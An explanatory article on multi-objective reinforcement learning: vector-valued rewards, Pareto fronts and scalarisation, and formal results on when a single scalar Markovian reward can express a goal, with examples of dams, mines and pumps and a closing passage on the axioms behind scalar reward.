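# Multi-objective reinforcement learning: what vector-valued rewards can represent that scalar rewards cannot

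## Decision problems with more than one reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a reward, a number that scores that step, and it learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate number for each objective at every step. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hydroelectric dam whose operator wants electricity, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. Engineers commonly combine such aims into a single reward before training. The central question of the field is when combining them is harmless and what to do when it isn't.

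### One reward

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Similarly, a reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current step.

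As a small example, suppose a dam's lake is either high or low. When it is high, the operator opens the gates, which generates 10 units of electricity and leaves the lake low. When it is low, the operator can wait, which generates nothing and gives an even chance that the lake will be high tomorrow, or release a trickle, which generates 1 unit and keeps the lake low. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The two policies worth comparing both open the gates when the lake is high, but when it is low, one waits and the other releases a trickle.

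Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *k* days from now by γ^*k*. The return of a single run is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic simple, a waiting operator whose lake refills at the first chance collects 10 + 0 + 2.5 = 12.5 over the first three days. A less lucky operator with the same policy collects only 10 in that time. The value of a policy is its expected return, which averages over this randomness.

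H and L are the values of starting with a high and a low lake. Under the waiting policy, H = 10 + 0.5L and L = 0.5 × (0.5H + 0.5L), which gives H = 12 and L = 4. Under the trickling policy, L = 1 + 0.5L, so L = 2 and H = 11. Waiting is better from either start. The equations above are Bellman equations, which split a state's value into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. They hold because the return is a sum, and most reinforcement learning algorithms are based on them.

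When each policy has a single value from a given start, those values rank all policies from worst to best. This ranking is called a policy ordering. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) restates a classical theorem that in a discounted problem like this one, at least one optimal policy is both deterministic (it never chooses actions at random) and stationary (it looks only at the current state). The search for an optimal policy can therefore be limited to policies of this kind.

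### A vector of rewards

Now add the farmers downstream. Suppose their canals can take the trickle but not the surge, so that a trickle day brings them 3 units of water and any other day brings none. Each step then has a vector reward: (10, 0) for opening the gates, (0, 0) for waiting, (1, 3) for the trickle. Nothing else in the MDP changes. The return is now a vector, and so is its expectation, the value vector, with one number for each objective:

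**V**^π = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + … | π]

where π is the policy and E the average over runs. Starting from a high lake, the waiting policy has value (12, 0) and the trickling policy (11, 3). When electricity was all that counted, waiting won. Now it gains one unit of electricity and loses three of water, and no arithmetic on the two vectors settles whether that is a good bargain.

Some policies are still easy to compare. Never opening the gates yields (0, 0), which is worse than (11, 3) on both objectives. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. Dominance gives only a partial ordering because in many pairs, such as waiting and trickling, neither policy dominates the other.

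The difficulty shows most plainly in a problem with one state and one decision, after which everything stops and there is nothing to discount. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with only the first mineral, to a site with only the second, or to a poorer site that has some of each. With illustrative numbers:

| Policy | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
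| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

A beats both B and C on the first objective but loses to both on the second. B also beats C on the first and loses on the second. None of the three dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal if the owner must pick one outright, and the vectors alone do not determine which is best.

A utility function can supply the missing information about what the owner wants. It turns a vector into a single number to maximise. Applying one is called scalarisation, which is linear when the function is a weighted sum. An owner who cares about the worse-served of two clients might use the smaller of the two components as the utility, which gives B a score of 4 and the others 0. In most of the literature, the only requirement is that the utility function be monotonically increasing, meaning that the score never falls when one objective increases and no other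 decreases.

A lexicographic order ranks objectives by strict priority, so a later objective counts only when policies tie exactly on all earlier ones. The owner picks A if objective 1 comes first, without considering objective 2, and picks C if objective 2 comes first. With objective 1 first, a policy worth (9.99, 1000) would still lose to A, which is worth (10, 0), because the two don't tie exactly on objective 1.

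### Where the subject came from

*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) cites Furukawa (1980) and White (1982) as early studies of vector-valued problems. Later writers build most on White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes*, partly because it showed that the classical theorem about simple policies does not hold when there are several objectives.

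Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White in which the agent stays in a single state and has three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action has value (10, 10), and neither of the other constant policies dominates it. Alternating between the first two actions does dominate it, with a value of about (15.8, 14.2). The alternating policy has to keep track of which action comes next, even though the state never changes. White also gave a dynamic programming method for computing sets of undominated values. According to the software guide *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, Mifrani corrected the finite-horizon version in 2025.

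Reinforcement learning researchers took up the problem in the 1990s. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) begins with an ass standing midway between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, a thief may empty the other. The ass cannot bear to lose either, so it stays put and starves. A weighted sum of food eaten and plates saved would get it moving, and Gábor and colleagues did not dispute this, but they developed a solution that ranks the objectives instead. It counts food only up to the amount the ass needs to survive, compares policies on that first, and breaks ties in favour of the policy that loses fewer plates. Without the cap, two policies would seldom tie on food, so the second objective would hardly ever matter. For fixed orderings of this kind, the paper gives conditions under which a stationary optimal policy exists, and learning algorithms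 to find it.

The opposing view is that none of this machinery is necessary. It is usually stated as the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, put forward in 2004. As quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), the hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...", where a scalar is a single number. That paper and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) study formally when the hypothesis holds.

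Sutton's claim differs from the later "reward is enough" hypothesis of Silver and others, which says that maximising reward suffices to produce intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to that hypothesis in *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing that a scalar is just a vector with one component, so methods for vector rewards also handle scalar rewards, but not the reverse. This is true, but it doesn't refute Sutton's claim. If he is right, every problem with a vector reward has an equivalent with a scalar reward, and the wider formalism adds nothing.

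### Three reasons to keep the objectives apart

Sutton's hypothesis is compatible with people having several objectives. Roijers and colleagues take it to imply that a designer can always convert a problem with several objectives into an ordinary MDP. To do so, the designer must first choose a scalarisation function, then find a single reward whose expected return equals the scalarised value for every policy. They describe three situations in which one of these steps is impossible, impractical or unwise.

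**The weights are unknown when training starts.** Suppose a city wants its transport system to cut both travel time and pollution. Economists can put a price on lost working hours, and the city must buy pollution credits, so a weighted sum is right in principle. But the market price of credits changes daily, and replanning the whole system each morning takes too long. The city can instead compute a coverage set in advance. This is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every utility function in a stated class, which here covers every possible price. Each day the city looks up the price and uses the policy that is optimal for it.

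**People want to see the options before they choose.** Suppose a new train line would make the system faster but spoil a fine view. Planners could price the view by the fall in nearby house prices, so scalarisation is still possible in principle. Roijers and colleagues object that setting weights requires people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which they find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, and harder still in a committee whose members disagree. The algorithm therefore produces the set of worthwhile policies with their value vectors, and the committee picks one without writing down a formula.

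**The preference is known but is not a weighted sum.** The mine owner who prefers B is an example, because no choice of weights ranks B first. Here the second step of the conversion fails, because the utility of a whole run is no longer the sum of the utilities of its time steps. Suppose the agent wants to make the smaller of its two totals as large as possible, and its last choice is between (4, 4) and (0, 5), ignoring discounting. If it already holds (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it holds (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5) rather than (9, 4). The right action therefore depends on the rewards the agent has already received. A designer can restore the sum by using an augmented state, which adds those accumulated rewards to the environment's state, but there may then be too many states for an algorithm to handle.

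Only the last of these reasons comes from the shape of the preference. In the other two, a single number may represent the preference perfectly well, but the designer does not have it in time. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* that the user ultimately gets a scalar utility from a policy, and they ask whether anyone can write that utility down when the agent has to learn. Someone who fully accepts the reward hypothesis can therefore still have good use for vector rewards.

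Hayes and colleagues add three more situations, which further relax when the user's preferences must be known. In the first, the agent asks the user about preferences while it learns. In the second, the preferences change over the years, as with military purchasing under successive governments. In the third, the user reviews a chosen policy before it runs and swaps it for another. They also object to how engineers choose scalar rewards in practice, which is to set some penalties, train the agent, and adjust until its behaviour seems acceptable. Their evidence is two studies of a wet clutch, which must engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions on the same task, and some of its policies were better than those of the first. Two studies of one device are weak evidence, and they count more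 against stopping at the first acceptable reward than against scalar rewards in general.

### The choices a designer faces

A designer with several objectives first has to establish what is already known about the preference among them and whether a single scalar reward can express it. If it can, and the weights are available before training, an ordinary MDP is enough.

If a scalar reward cannot represent the preference, the designer needs another formulation. A non-linear utility function requires choosing whether to apply it to the average return over many runs (scalarised expected return, SER) or to each run's return before averaging (expected scalarised return, ESR). A lexicographic order suits problems where no gain in a lower-priority objective justifies a loss in a higher-priority one. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one expected return subject to limits on others, so any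 policy within the limits is preferred to any policy outside them. If the preference will only be known later, the designer can seek a coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for each preference that might arise.

The designer must next decide whether the policy may choose at random. A coin toss between A and C gives (5, 5) on average, which is better than B on both objectives, but each run yields nothing on one of them. That may be fine for a mine that repeats the decision every week, but Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicine this way. The designer must also decide whether the policy may use the time or past rewards, as White's alternating agent has to.

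These answers determine what counts as a solution, so they should come before the choice of algorithm. Settling them first can also save computation. Many authors have assumed that the solution is the whole Pareto front, which in most cases of interest contains an exponential or even infinite number of points, as *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (Mandow, Perez-de-la-Cruz and Pozas, 2021) shows. A designer who knows that the utility is linear, or who can allow random policies, needs only a much smaller set.

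If training produces more than one policy, someone has to choose among them. When there are only a few, a table of their value vectors is enough to choose from. For larger sets, Hayes and colleagues describe a method that shows the user pairs of options, asks which is better, and fits a model of the user's utility function to the answers.

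## What it means for a reward to express a goal, and when one number is enough

Saying that a scalar reward expresses a goal can mean that it passes any of three tests. The weakest requires the reward to make one chosen policy optimal. A stricter test requires it to make all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. The strictest requires it to rank every pair of policies correctly, including pairs of bad ones. Many goals pass only the weakest test. The designer must also decide whether the reward has to work in one known environment (an MDP without its reward) or in many.

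### Making one policy optimal

If the desired policy is deterministic and stationary, a suitable reward always exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) constructs one that is 0 for the action the desired policy takes in the current state and −1 for any other. The desired policy then has a return of 0, and any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches has a negative expected return. This works whatever the transition probabilities are. A dam operator who wants the trickling policy would penalize waiting when the lake is low and keeping the gates shut when it is high.

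The result is nearly trivial, because the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent nothing to discover. It also covers only deterministic policies. In rock, paper, scissors, no Markovian reward makes "play each with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because a mixture of moves is optimal only if each move is also optimal on its own.

### Making exactly the acceptable policies optimal

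Abel and colleagues start from a set of acceptable deterministic policies and look for a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. Their main counterexample has two states with two actions in each. For a concrete version, suppose the dam's operator runs either the east pump or the west pump in each of two periods, day and night. To spread the wear, the operator accepts only policies that use different pumps by day and by night. With the day pump written first, EW and WE are acceptable, and EE and WW are not.

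No Markovian reward makes only EW and WE optimal. The value of each policy is a day total, which depends only on the day pump, plus a night total, which depends only on the night pump. EW and WE together use the same four totals as EE and WW together, so

V(EW) + V(WE) = V(EE) + V(WW).

If EW and WE both have the highest possible value *v*, then the values of EE and WW also add up to 2*v*. Neither can exceed *v*, so both equal *v* and are optimal. Abel and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the designer can choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

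This happens because a Markovian reward scores the action in one state without regard to the actions in other states. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markovian reward if and only if each state has a list of permitted actions and the set consists of all policies that choose only from these lists. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails this condition, because if going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then so is going north in one cell and east in the next.

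Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can therefore make one policy better than the other, but few designers would mind this limitation.

They also consider a looser test, in which each acceptable policy must beat every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies need not tie. Suppose the operator objects only to WW. The other three cannot all tie, because the equation above would then give WW the same value. But a reward of 1 for each shift on the east pump and 0 for each shift on the west pump puts all three above WW. Sharing the wear fails even the looser test, because EW and WE cannot both beat EE and WW when the two pairs have the same sum.

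A designer can check by computer whether a scalar reward can express a particular goal. The method of Abel and colleagues first computes how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these visit frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that none exist. It only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state, because any other policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and it must pass through one of these neighbours on the way.

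The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards may take any value. If the designer allows only a few values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share tended to rise as the acceptable policies became less alike. The counterexamples are therefore probably not rare. But people don't choose goals at random, so we can't infer from these shares how often a designer will meet the problem.

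### Separating policies with thresholds

A vector reward can express the pump goal if the designer sets a threshold for each objective and gives the agent nothing to maximise. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) counts a policy as acceptable when its value reaches the threshold on every objective.

The condition for success is geometric. Each policy is a point in a plane, with its discounted use of the west pump by day on the horizontal axis and by night on the vertical axis. With γ = 0.9 and a start by day, the four policies form a rectangle: EE at (0, 0), WE at (5.3, 0), EW at (0, 4.7) and WW at (5.3, 4.7). The acceptable policies are at opposite corners.

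One scalar reward with one threshold corresponds to a straight line, with the acceptable policies on one side and the unacceptable ones on the other. Miura's condition is that such a line exists if and only if the convex hull of the acceptable policies doesn't touch the convex hull of the unacceptable ones. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents. Here the hulls are the two diagonals of the rectangle, which cross in the middle, so no line separates the policies.

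Two thresholds give two lines. Applied to the pumps, Miura's solution pays (1, −1) for each shift on the west pump and (0, 0) for the east, with thresholds of 2 and −8:

| Policy | Value vector | At least 2 on the first? | At least −8 on the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EE | (0, 0) | no | yes |
| EW | (4.7, −4.7) | yes | yes |
| WE | (5.3, −5.3) | yes | yes |
| WW | (10, −10) | yes | no |

On the plane, the thresholds are two parallel lines. The strip between them contains the acceptable corners and leaves out the other two.

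Miura proves that a vector reward with thresholds can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. The reward needs at most one component per unacceptable policy. Deterministic policies always meet this condition if no acceptable policy has the same visit frequencies as an unacceptable one. This is because each deterministic policy is a corner of the region formed by all policies, and a corner never lies in the convex hull of other points in the region.

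Policies that choose at random can violate the condition. The policy of tossing a coin at every shift is at the centre of the rectangle, halfway between EW and WE. If that policy is unacceptable but EW and WE are acceptable, no set of thresholds, however large, can express the goal.

### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate argue that a reward must correctly rank the imperfect policies that training produces, as well as identify the best policy, because training seldom finds the optimum in complex environments such as those in robotics. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for comparing formalisms by the rankings they can produce.

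Abel and colleagues discuss a grid world where the agent should reach a goal cell quickly and another cell contains fire. Entering either cell ends the run. Standing at the start forever is useless, but walking into the fire is worse. If the designer uses the simple construction from earlier, with −1 for every departure from the quickest route, and γ = 0.9, an agent that never moves has a return of −10. An agent that follows the route until it is beside the fire and then steps in has departed from the route only once, so its return is no worse than −1. The quickest route is still optimal, but this reward ranks walking into the fire above standing still, so an agent that learns to stop standing still may learn to walk into the fire instead.

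A scalar reward with a large enough penalty for the fire fixes this example. The example shows only that getting the optimum right is too weak a test. It doesn't show that a designer needs the whole ranking, which includes countless pairs of policies that no training run would produce. In a small problem that a planner can solve exactly, the designer doesn't need the whole ranking. In a large one, the designer needs the right order among the policies that training might reach, and nobody can list those in advance. A reward that ranks every policy correctly is certain to be good enough, but one that gets some of the ranking wrong may still work well. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer can lose by approximating a multi-objective ranking with a scalar reward.

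### Why only weighted sums work

Skalse and Abate consider any rule that ranks policies by their value vectors alone. It can be a utility function, a strict priority or anything else, and the policies may choose at random. They prove that if any scalar Markovian reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

where s is the state, a the action and k the number of objectives. A designer therefore gains nothing by looking for a cleverer scalar reward once every weighted sum has failed. The theorem concerns the ranking and not the formula behind it. Ranking policies by the cube of a weighted sum, for example, gives the same order as ranking them by the sum itself. The theorem also applies within a single, fully known environment.

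The proof uses visit frequencies. Suppose a scalar reward R reproduces the ranking. The ranking depends only on the policies' values on the objectives, so two policies with the same value on every objective must tie, and therefore must have the same value under R.

If a policy tries every action in every state with nonzero probability, any small enough change to its visit frequencies that the environment permits gives the visit frequencies of another policy. If the change leaves the value on every objective the same, the two policies tie, so their values under R are also equal. The value under R therefore doesn't change in any direction in which the values under R₁ to R_k all stay the same. By a standard result of linear algebra, the value under R is then a weighted sum of the values on the k objectives, plus a constant that doesn't affect the order of the policies.

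Skalse and Abate start their argument from an arbitrary policy, but the starting policy has to randomise. A deterministic policy is at a corner of the set of policies, so it cannot be changed in some directions.

They describe the theorem as a counterpart of one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group. Suppose each member has a utility function, the group has one too, and whenever each member expects equal utility from two lotteries, so does the group. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In reinforcement learning, the objectives take the place of the members and complete runs take the place of the outcomes. The older proof doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes a finite number of outcomes and covers every lottery over them. An MDP can have infinitely many runs, and its policies can produce only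 some of the lotteries.

The mine owner who ranks policies by their smaller component illustrates the theorem. A, worth (10, 0), and C, worth (0, 10), tie for last, so a scalar reward that reproduces the ranking must give them the same expected reward *v*. A coin toss between them then has an expected reward of ½*v* + ½*v* = *v*. But the toss is worth (5, 5), so the owner ranks it above A, C and even B, which is worth (4, 4). The toss would therefore need an expected reward higher than *v*, so no scalar reward can reproduce the owner's ranking.

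If the owner must pick a site outright, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the others ranks the three sites correctly. This reward is also a weighted sum of the two objectives, with a weight of −0.5 on each and a constant of 5 added. The negative weights penalize both minerals, and no positive weights would put B first. But this reward also ties the coin toss with A and C for last place, when the owner would rank it first. No scalar reward ranks both the sites and their mixtures correctly.

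### Rankings that a scalar reward cannot reproduce

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common rules. Each is inexpressible except in cases where the rule has nothing left to trade off:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a scalar reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first objective, then by the next if there is an exact tie, and so on | All objectives that vary between policies rank them in the same order or in exact reverse |
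| Best worst objective | By the lowest component of the value vector | The same objective is lowest for every policy |
| Satisfied thresholds | By the number of thresholds reached | Every threshold is reached by all policies or by none |
| Constraint | By the first objective if it is below a limit, and by the second among policies that reach the limit | Both objectives rank policies alike, or all policies reach the limit, or none does |

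The mine also shows why a weighted sum cannot represent strict priority. Suppose objective 1 has strict priority over objective 2. Choosing A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6 has the value (4, 6), which must rank above B's (4, 4) because it ties on objective 1 and is better on objective 2. A weighted sum ranks it above B only if objective 2 has a positive weight, say 0.01 against a weight of 1 for objective 1. Lowering the probability of A slightly then gives (3.99, 6.01), which must rank below B because it is worse on objective 1, but it scores 4.0501 and B scores 4.04. A smaller positive weight on objective 2 causes the same error for policies even closer to B on objective 1, and a weight of zero leaves the original tie unbroken. A large enough weight on objective 1 can still approximate strict priority well enough for many practical purposes.

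An expected scalar reward cannot express a threshold, because a threshold makes the ranking jump. Suppose the owner scores a policy 1 if it reaches 5 on objective 1 and 0 otherwise, then raises the probability of choosing A rather than C from 0 to 1. The score stays at 0 until the probability reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. Expected reward changes at a constant rate as the probability rises, so it cannot rank the policies within each side equally and also rank one side above the other. The constraint fails for a related reason. A gain in the second objective has no value for a policy below the limit, but a weighted sum gives that gain the same value everywhere.

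Skalse and Abate give soft versions of several of these rules. In one, for example, the lowest component counts most, but the others count too. Soft versions are easier to train with because small changes to a policy have small effects. However, they are still not weighted sums, so in general no scalar reward can express them.

### A hierarchy of formalisms

If a Markovian scalar reward is not enough, the designer needs to know how much more each alternative can express. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. For stationary policies, the formalisms most relevant here form a chain, from the least expressive to the most:

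| Formalism | How it ranks policies | A ranking that the previous level cannot always express |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian reward | By the expected return of one reward | |
| Reward machine | In the same way, but the reward may also depend on a finite memory of the run | Run a different pump by night from the one used by day |
| ESR | By the average utility of single runs | Maximise the average reward per step over an endless run |
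| SER | By the utility of the average return | Make a particular run at least 50% likely, with no credit for more |
| Any ordering of value vectors | Directly by the value vector, without a utility function | Strict priority among objectives that vary continuously |
| Any ordering of policies | Without restriction | Prefer one of two policies that differ only in states never reached |

ESR needs only one reward to reach its full expressive power. The proof uses a reward and discount factor that give every distinct run a different return. Because the return identifies the run, a utility function can assign any score to any run. In principle, then, adding more rewards to ESR doesn't let a designer express anything new. However, the utility function in this proof can be highly irregular, and Subramani and colleagues point out that a computer with finite precision couldn't tell all the returns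 apart. With separate rewards, a designer can get the same effect using a simple function, such as the smaller of two totals.

SER, in contrast, needs many rewards to be fully expressive, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Its value vector then lists the visit frequency of each combination. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions would need 400 rewards. With only two or three, SER is still more expressive than a weighted sum but may be much less expressive than its ranking in the table.

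SER is also no longer more expressive than ESR if policies can use memory. Suppose one operator tosses a coin on the first day and then follows EW or WE forever, depending on the result. Another tosses a coin at every shift. In expectation, both use each pump on half of all day shifts and half of all night shifts, so their visit frequencies are the same. Any value vector built from step-by-step rewards is therefore the same for both, and SER must rank them equally. But the second operator runs the same pump by day and by night half the time, which the first never does. ESR can rank them differently because it scores whole runs.

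A formalism higher in the table is not necessarily a better choice. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general, though they didn't study this. A reasonable person also might not want the rankings that only the upper levels can express. When there are finitely many possible runs, any ranking of lotteries that ESR cannot produce violates one of the standard axioms of rational choice.

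### Enlarging the state or fitting the reward to the environment

Some goals that a scalar reward cannot express become expressible if the state records past actions, much as an augmented state records past rewards. For example, suppose the goal is to share wear between two pumps. If the night state records which pump ran during the day, a reward of 1 for running the other pump makes sharing the wear optimal.

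Remembering one choice adds few states here, but a goal that depends on more of the past can require many more. Remembering the last 10 choices between two pumps multiplies the number of states by up to 1,024, and remembering the last 20 can multiply it by more than a million. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markovian rewards, and they assume the designer cannot change the state. Many designers do have some control over it. When a reward cannot express a goal like pump-sharing, they have a reason to record more of the past in the state, provided a short memory is enough.

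A larger state doesn't help the mine owner, because the whole run is one choice and there is no history to record. A coin toss between A and C still earns the average of their rewards. More generally, a reward on an enlarged state is still a function of the run, so it can express only the rankings possible under ESR, and not those that require SER, however much history the state includes.

Another option is to design the reward for one known environment. Skalse and Abate describe a tree-shaped environment, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state until the run is effectively over. Only one path leads to each final state, so the designer can give each path any score by attaching that score to the end of the run. An ordinary scalar reward can then express any objective that ESR can. The method fails in an environment with loops, because many different paths can lead to the same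 final state.

Knowing the environment also helps a designer write rewards for goals about what is possible. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must avoid places it couldn't return from. In a building with a known plan, the designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalise entering them. If someone later fits a door that locks behind the agent, the list is wrong, although the instruction hasn't changed. Skalse and Abate prove that for any goal of this type, a suitable scalar reward exists in each individual environment. No single reward works in all of them, unless the goal never really depended on what was possible.

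Abel and colleagues reach a similar result for their sets of acceptable policies. A goal can be expressible in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. If the designer can list the possible environments and they have the same states and actions, the designer can use the linear program to search for one reward that works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate object that fitting a reward in this way takes a great deal of work and requires the knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. The objection is weaker when the agent trains in a simulator, because the designer already has the simulator's rules. But such an agent usually has to work in a different environment afterwards, where a reward fitted to the simulator may express a different goal.

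## Testing a preference against the axioms behind scalar reward

A designer can also start with the person whose preference the agent should serve, and ask them questions that mention no particular environment. Bowling and colleagues worked out which answers guarantee that a scalar reward exists. In their framework, a history is a finite record of what the agent observes and does, and a lottery assigns probabilities to histories. A policy running in an environment produces a lottery, so someone who can compare lotteries can compare policies. For endless runs, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, at every length beyond some point, the person ranks its lottery at least as high.

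### Five questions to ask

Let X, Y and Z be lotteries. X ≿ Y means the person finds X at least as good as Y, and X ~ Y means the person is indifferent. The mixture *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise.

*Can you compare any two lotteries?* Completeness requires X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both, for every pair. A city council that ranks one transport plan above another only when all its members agree fails this test if they disagree about any pair. Such disagreement is different from indifference, because an indifferent council would prefer whichever plan was made slightly cheaper, while the members of a divided council may still disagree.

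A preference is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. A council that decides by majority vote can violate transitivity. Suppose its three members rank three plans, from best to worst, as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two members prefer plan 1 to plan 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

Independence requires that a preference between X and Y stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option Z in the same proportion. Formally, X ≿ Y exactly when *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≿ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for every Z and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. The mine owner who ranks policies by the smaller component of their average violates this. The owner is indifferent between A, worth (10, 0), and C, worth (0, 10). But mixing each half and half with C turns A into a coin toss between A and C, which averages (5, 5), and leaves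 C unchanged, so the owner now prefers the coin toss.

*If Y lies between X and Z, is there a gamble on X and Z that you would find exactly as good as Y?* Continuity requires that whenever X ≿ Y ≿ Z, there is some probability p for which getting X with probability p and Z otherwise is exactly as good as Y. Suppose a dam operator gives avoiding floods absolute priority over generating electricity. X is an ordinary day with a little extra electricity, Y is an ordinary day, and Z is a flood. The operator prefers X to Y, but prefers Y to any gamble with even a tiny chance of Z, so no such p exists.

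These four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on choice under risk. They proved that a person's preference satisfies all four if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome. When the outcomes are whole histories, this is ESR in its most general form, in which the utility may be any function of the history. The reward at each step can then be defined as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened.

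The fifth question removes that dependence. *If some step came first, would your preferences about what follows stay the same, except for becoming weaker by a fixed factor?* Bowling and colleagues make this precise by using coin tosses to compare the strengths of two preferences. X beats Y by as much as V beats W if you are indifferent between a fair toss for X or W and a fair toss for Y or V. An uneven coin can express any other ratio, such as one margin being half as large as the other.

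Write *t*·X for the step *t* followed by X. Temporal γ-indifference requires that, for every step *t*, some number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 satisfies

1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·X) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) Y ~ 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·Y) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) X

for all X and Y. In other words, putting *t* first multiplies the lead of X over Y by γ(*t*), whatever X and Y are. For example, let *t* be an idle day with γ(*t*) = 0.5, let X be opening the gates for 10 units of electricity, and let Y be nothing. The left side is a two-thirds chance of 10 units after an idle day, and the right side is a one-third chance of 10 units at once. Both are worth about 3.3.

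The operator's preference for using different pumps by day and by night violates this axiom. If the operator prefers one pump for the night shift alone, running that pump during the day reverses the preference. If the operator has no preference for the night shift alone, running either pump during the day creates one. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference or create one.

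Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward *r* and a discount γ, each depending only on the current step, such that

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)

for every step *t* and following history *h*, and the person ranks lotteries by the expectation of *u*. The empty history has utility 0. The discount may vary from step to step. It can be 0 at a step that ends an episode, for example, and 1 where delay doesn't matter. An ordinary MDP with a single γ therefore needs a further condition, namely that every step weakens later preferences by the same factor.

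In principle, a designer can also find the rewards and the discount by asking a person questions. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that takes each possible step, done once and done twice in a row, and sorts these short histories from worst to best. For each of the others, it then searches for the gamble between the best and the worst that the person finds equally good. The probabilities in these gambles determine the utilities. The utility of a single step is its reward, and the discount follows because the same step done twice is worth *r* + γ*r*. The number of operations grows only a little faster than the number of possible steps, but the algorithm relies on precise, consistent answers about gambles, which few people could give.

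### Earlier versions of the axioms

Bowling and colleagues build on two papers that differ in what the person compares. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, objects to asking people to compare finished runs. If an operator risked a flood but none occurred, it is unclear whether to judge the run by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis therefore has the person compare pairs, each consisting of a starting state and a policy, before any outcome is known. From seven axioms he derives a reward and a discount that may depend on the state and action. The discount may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering.

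To show why a fixed discount is not enough, Pitis imagines a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns values to several routes with jumps. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which wrongly ranks the high path below the middle one. He shows that this reversal occurs for every fixed discount below 1.

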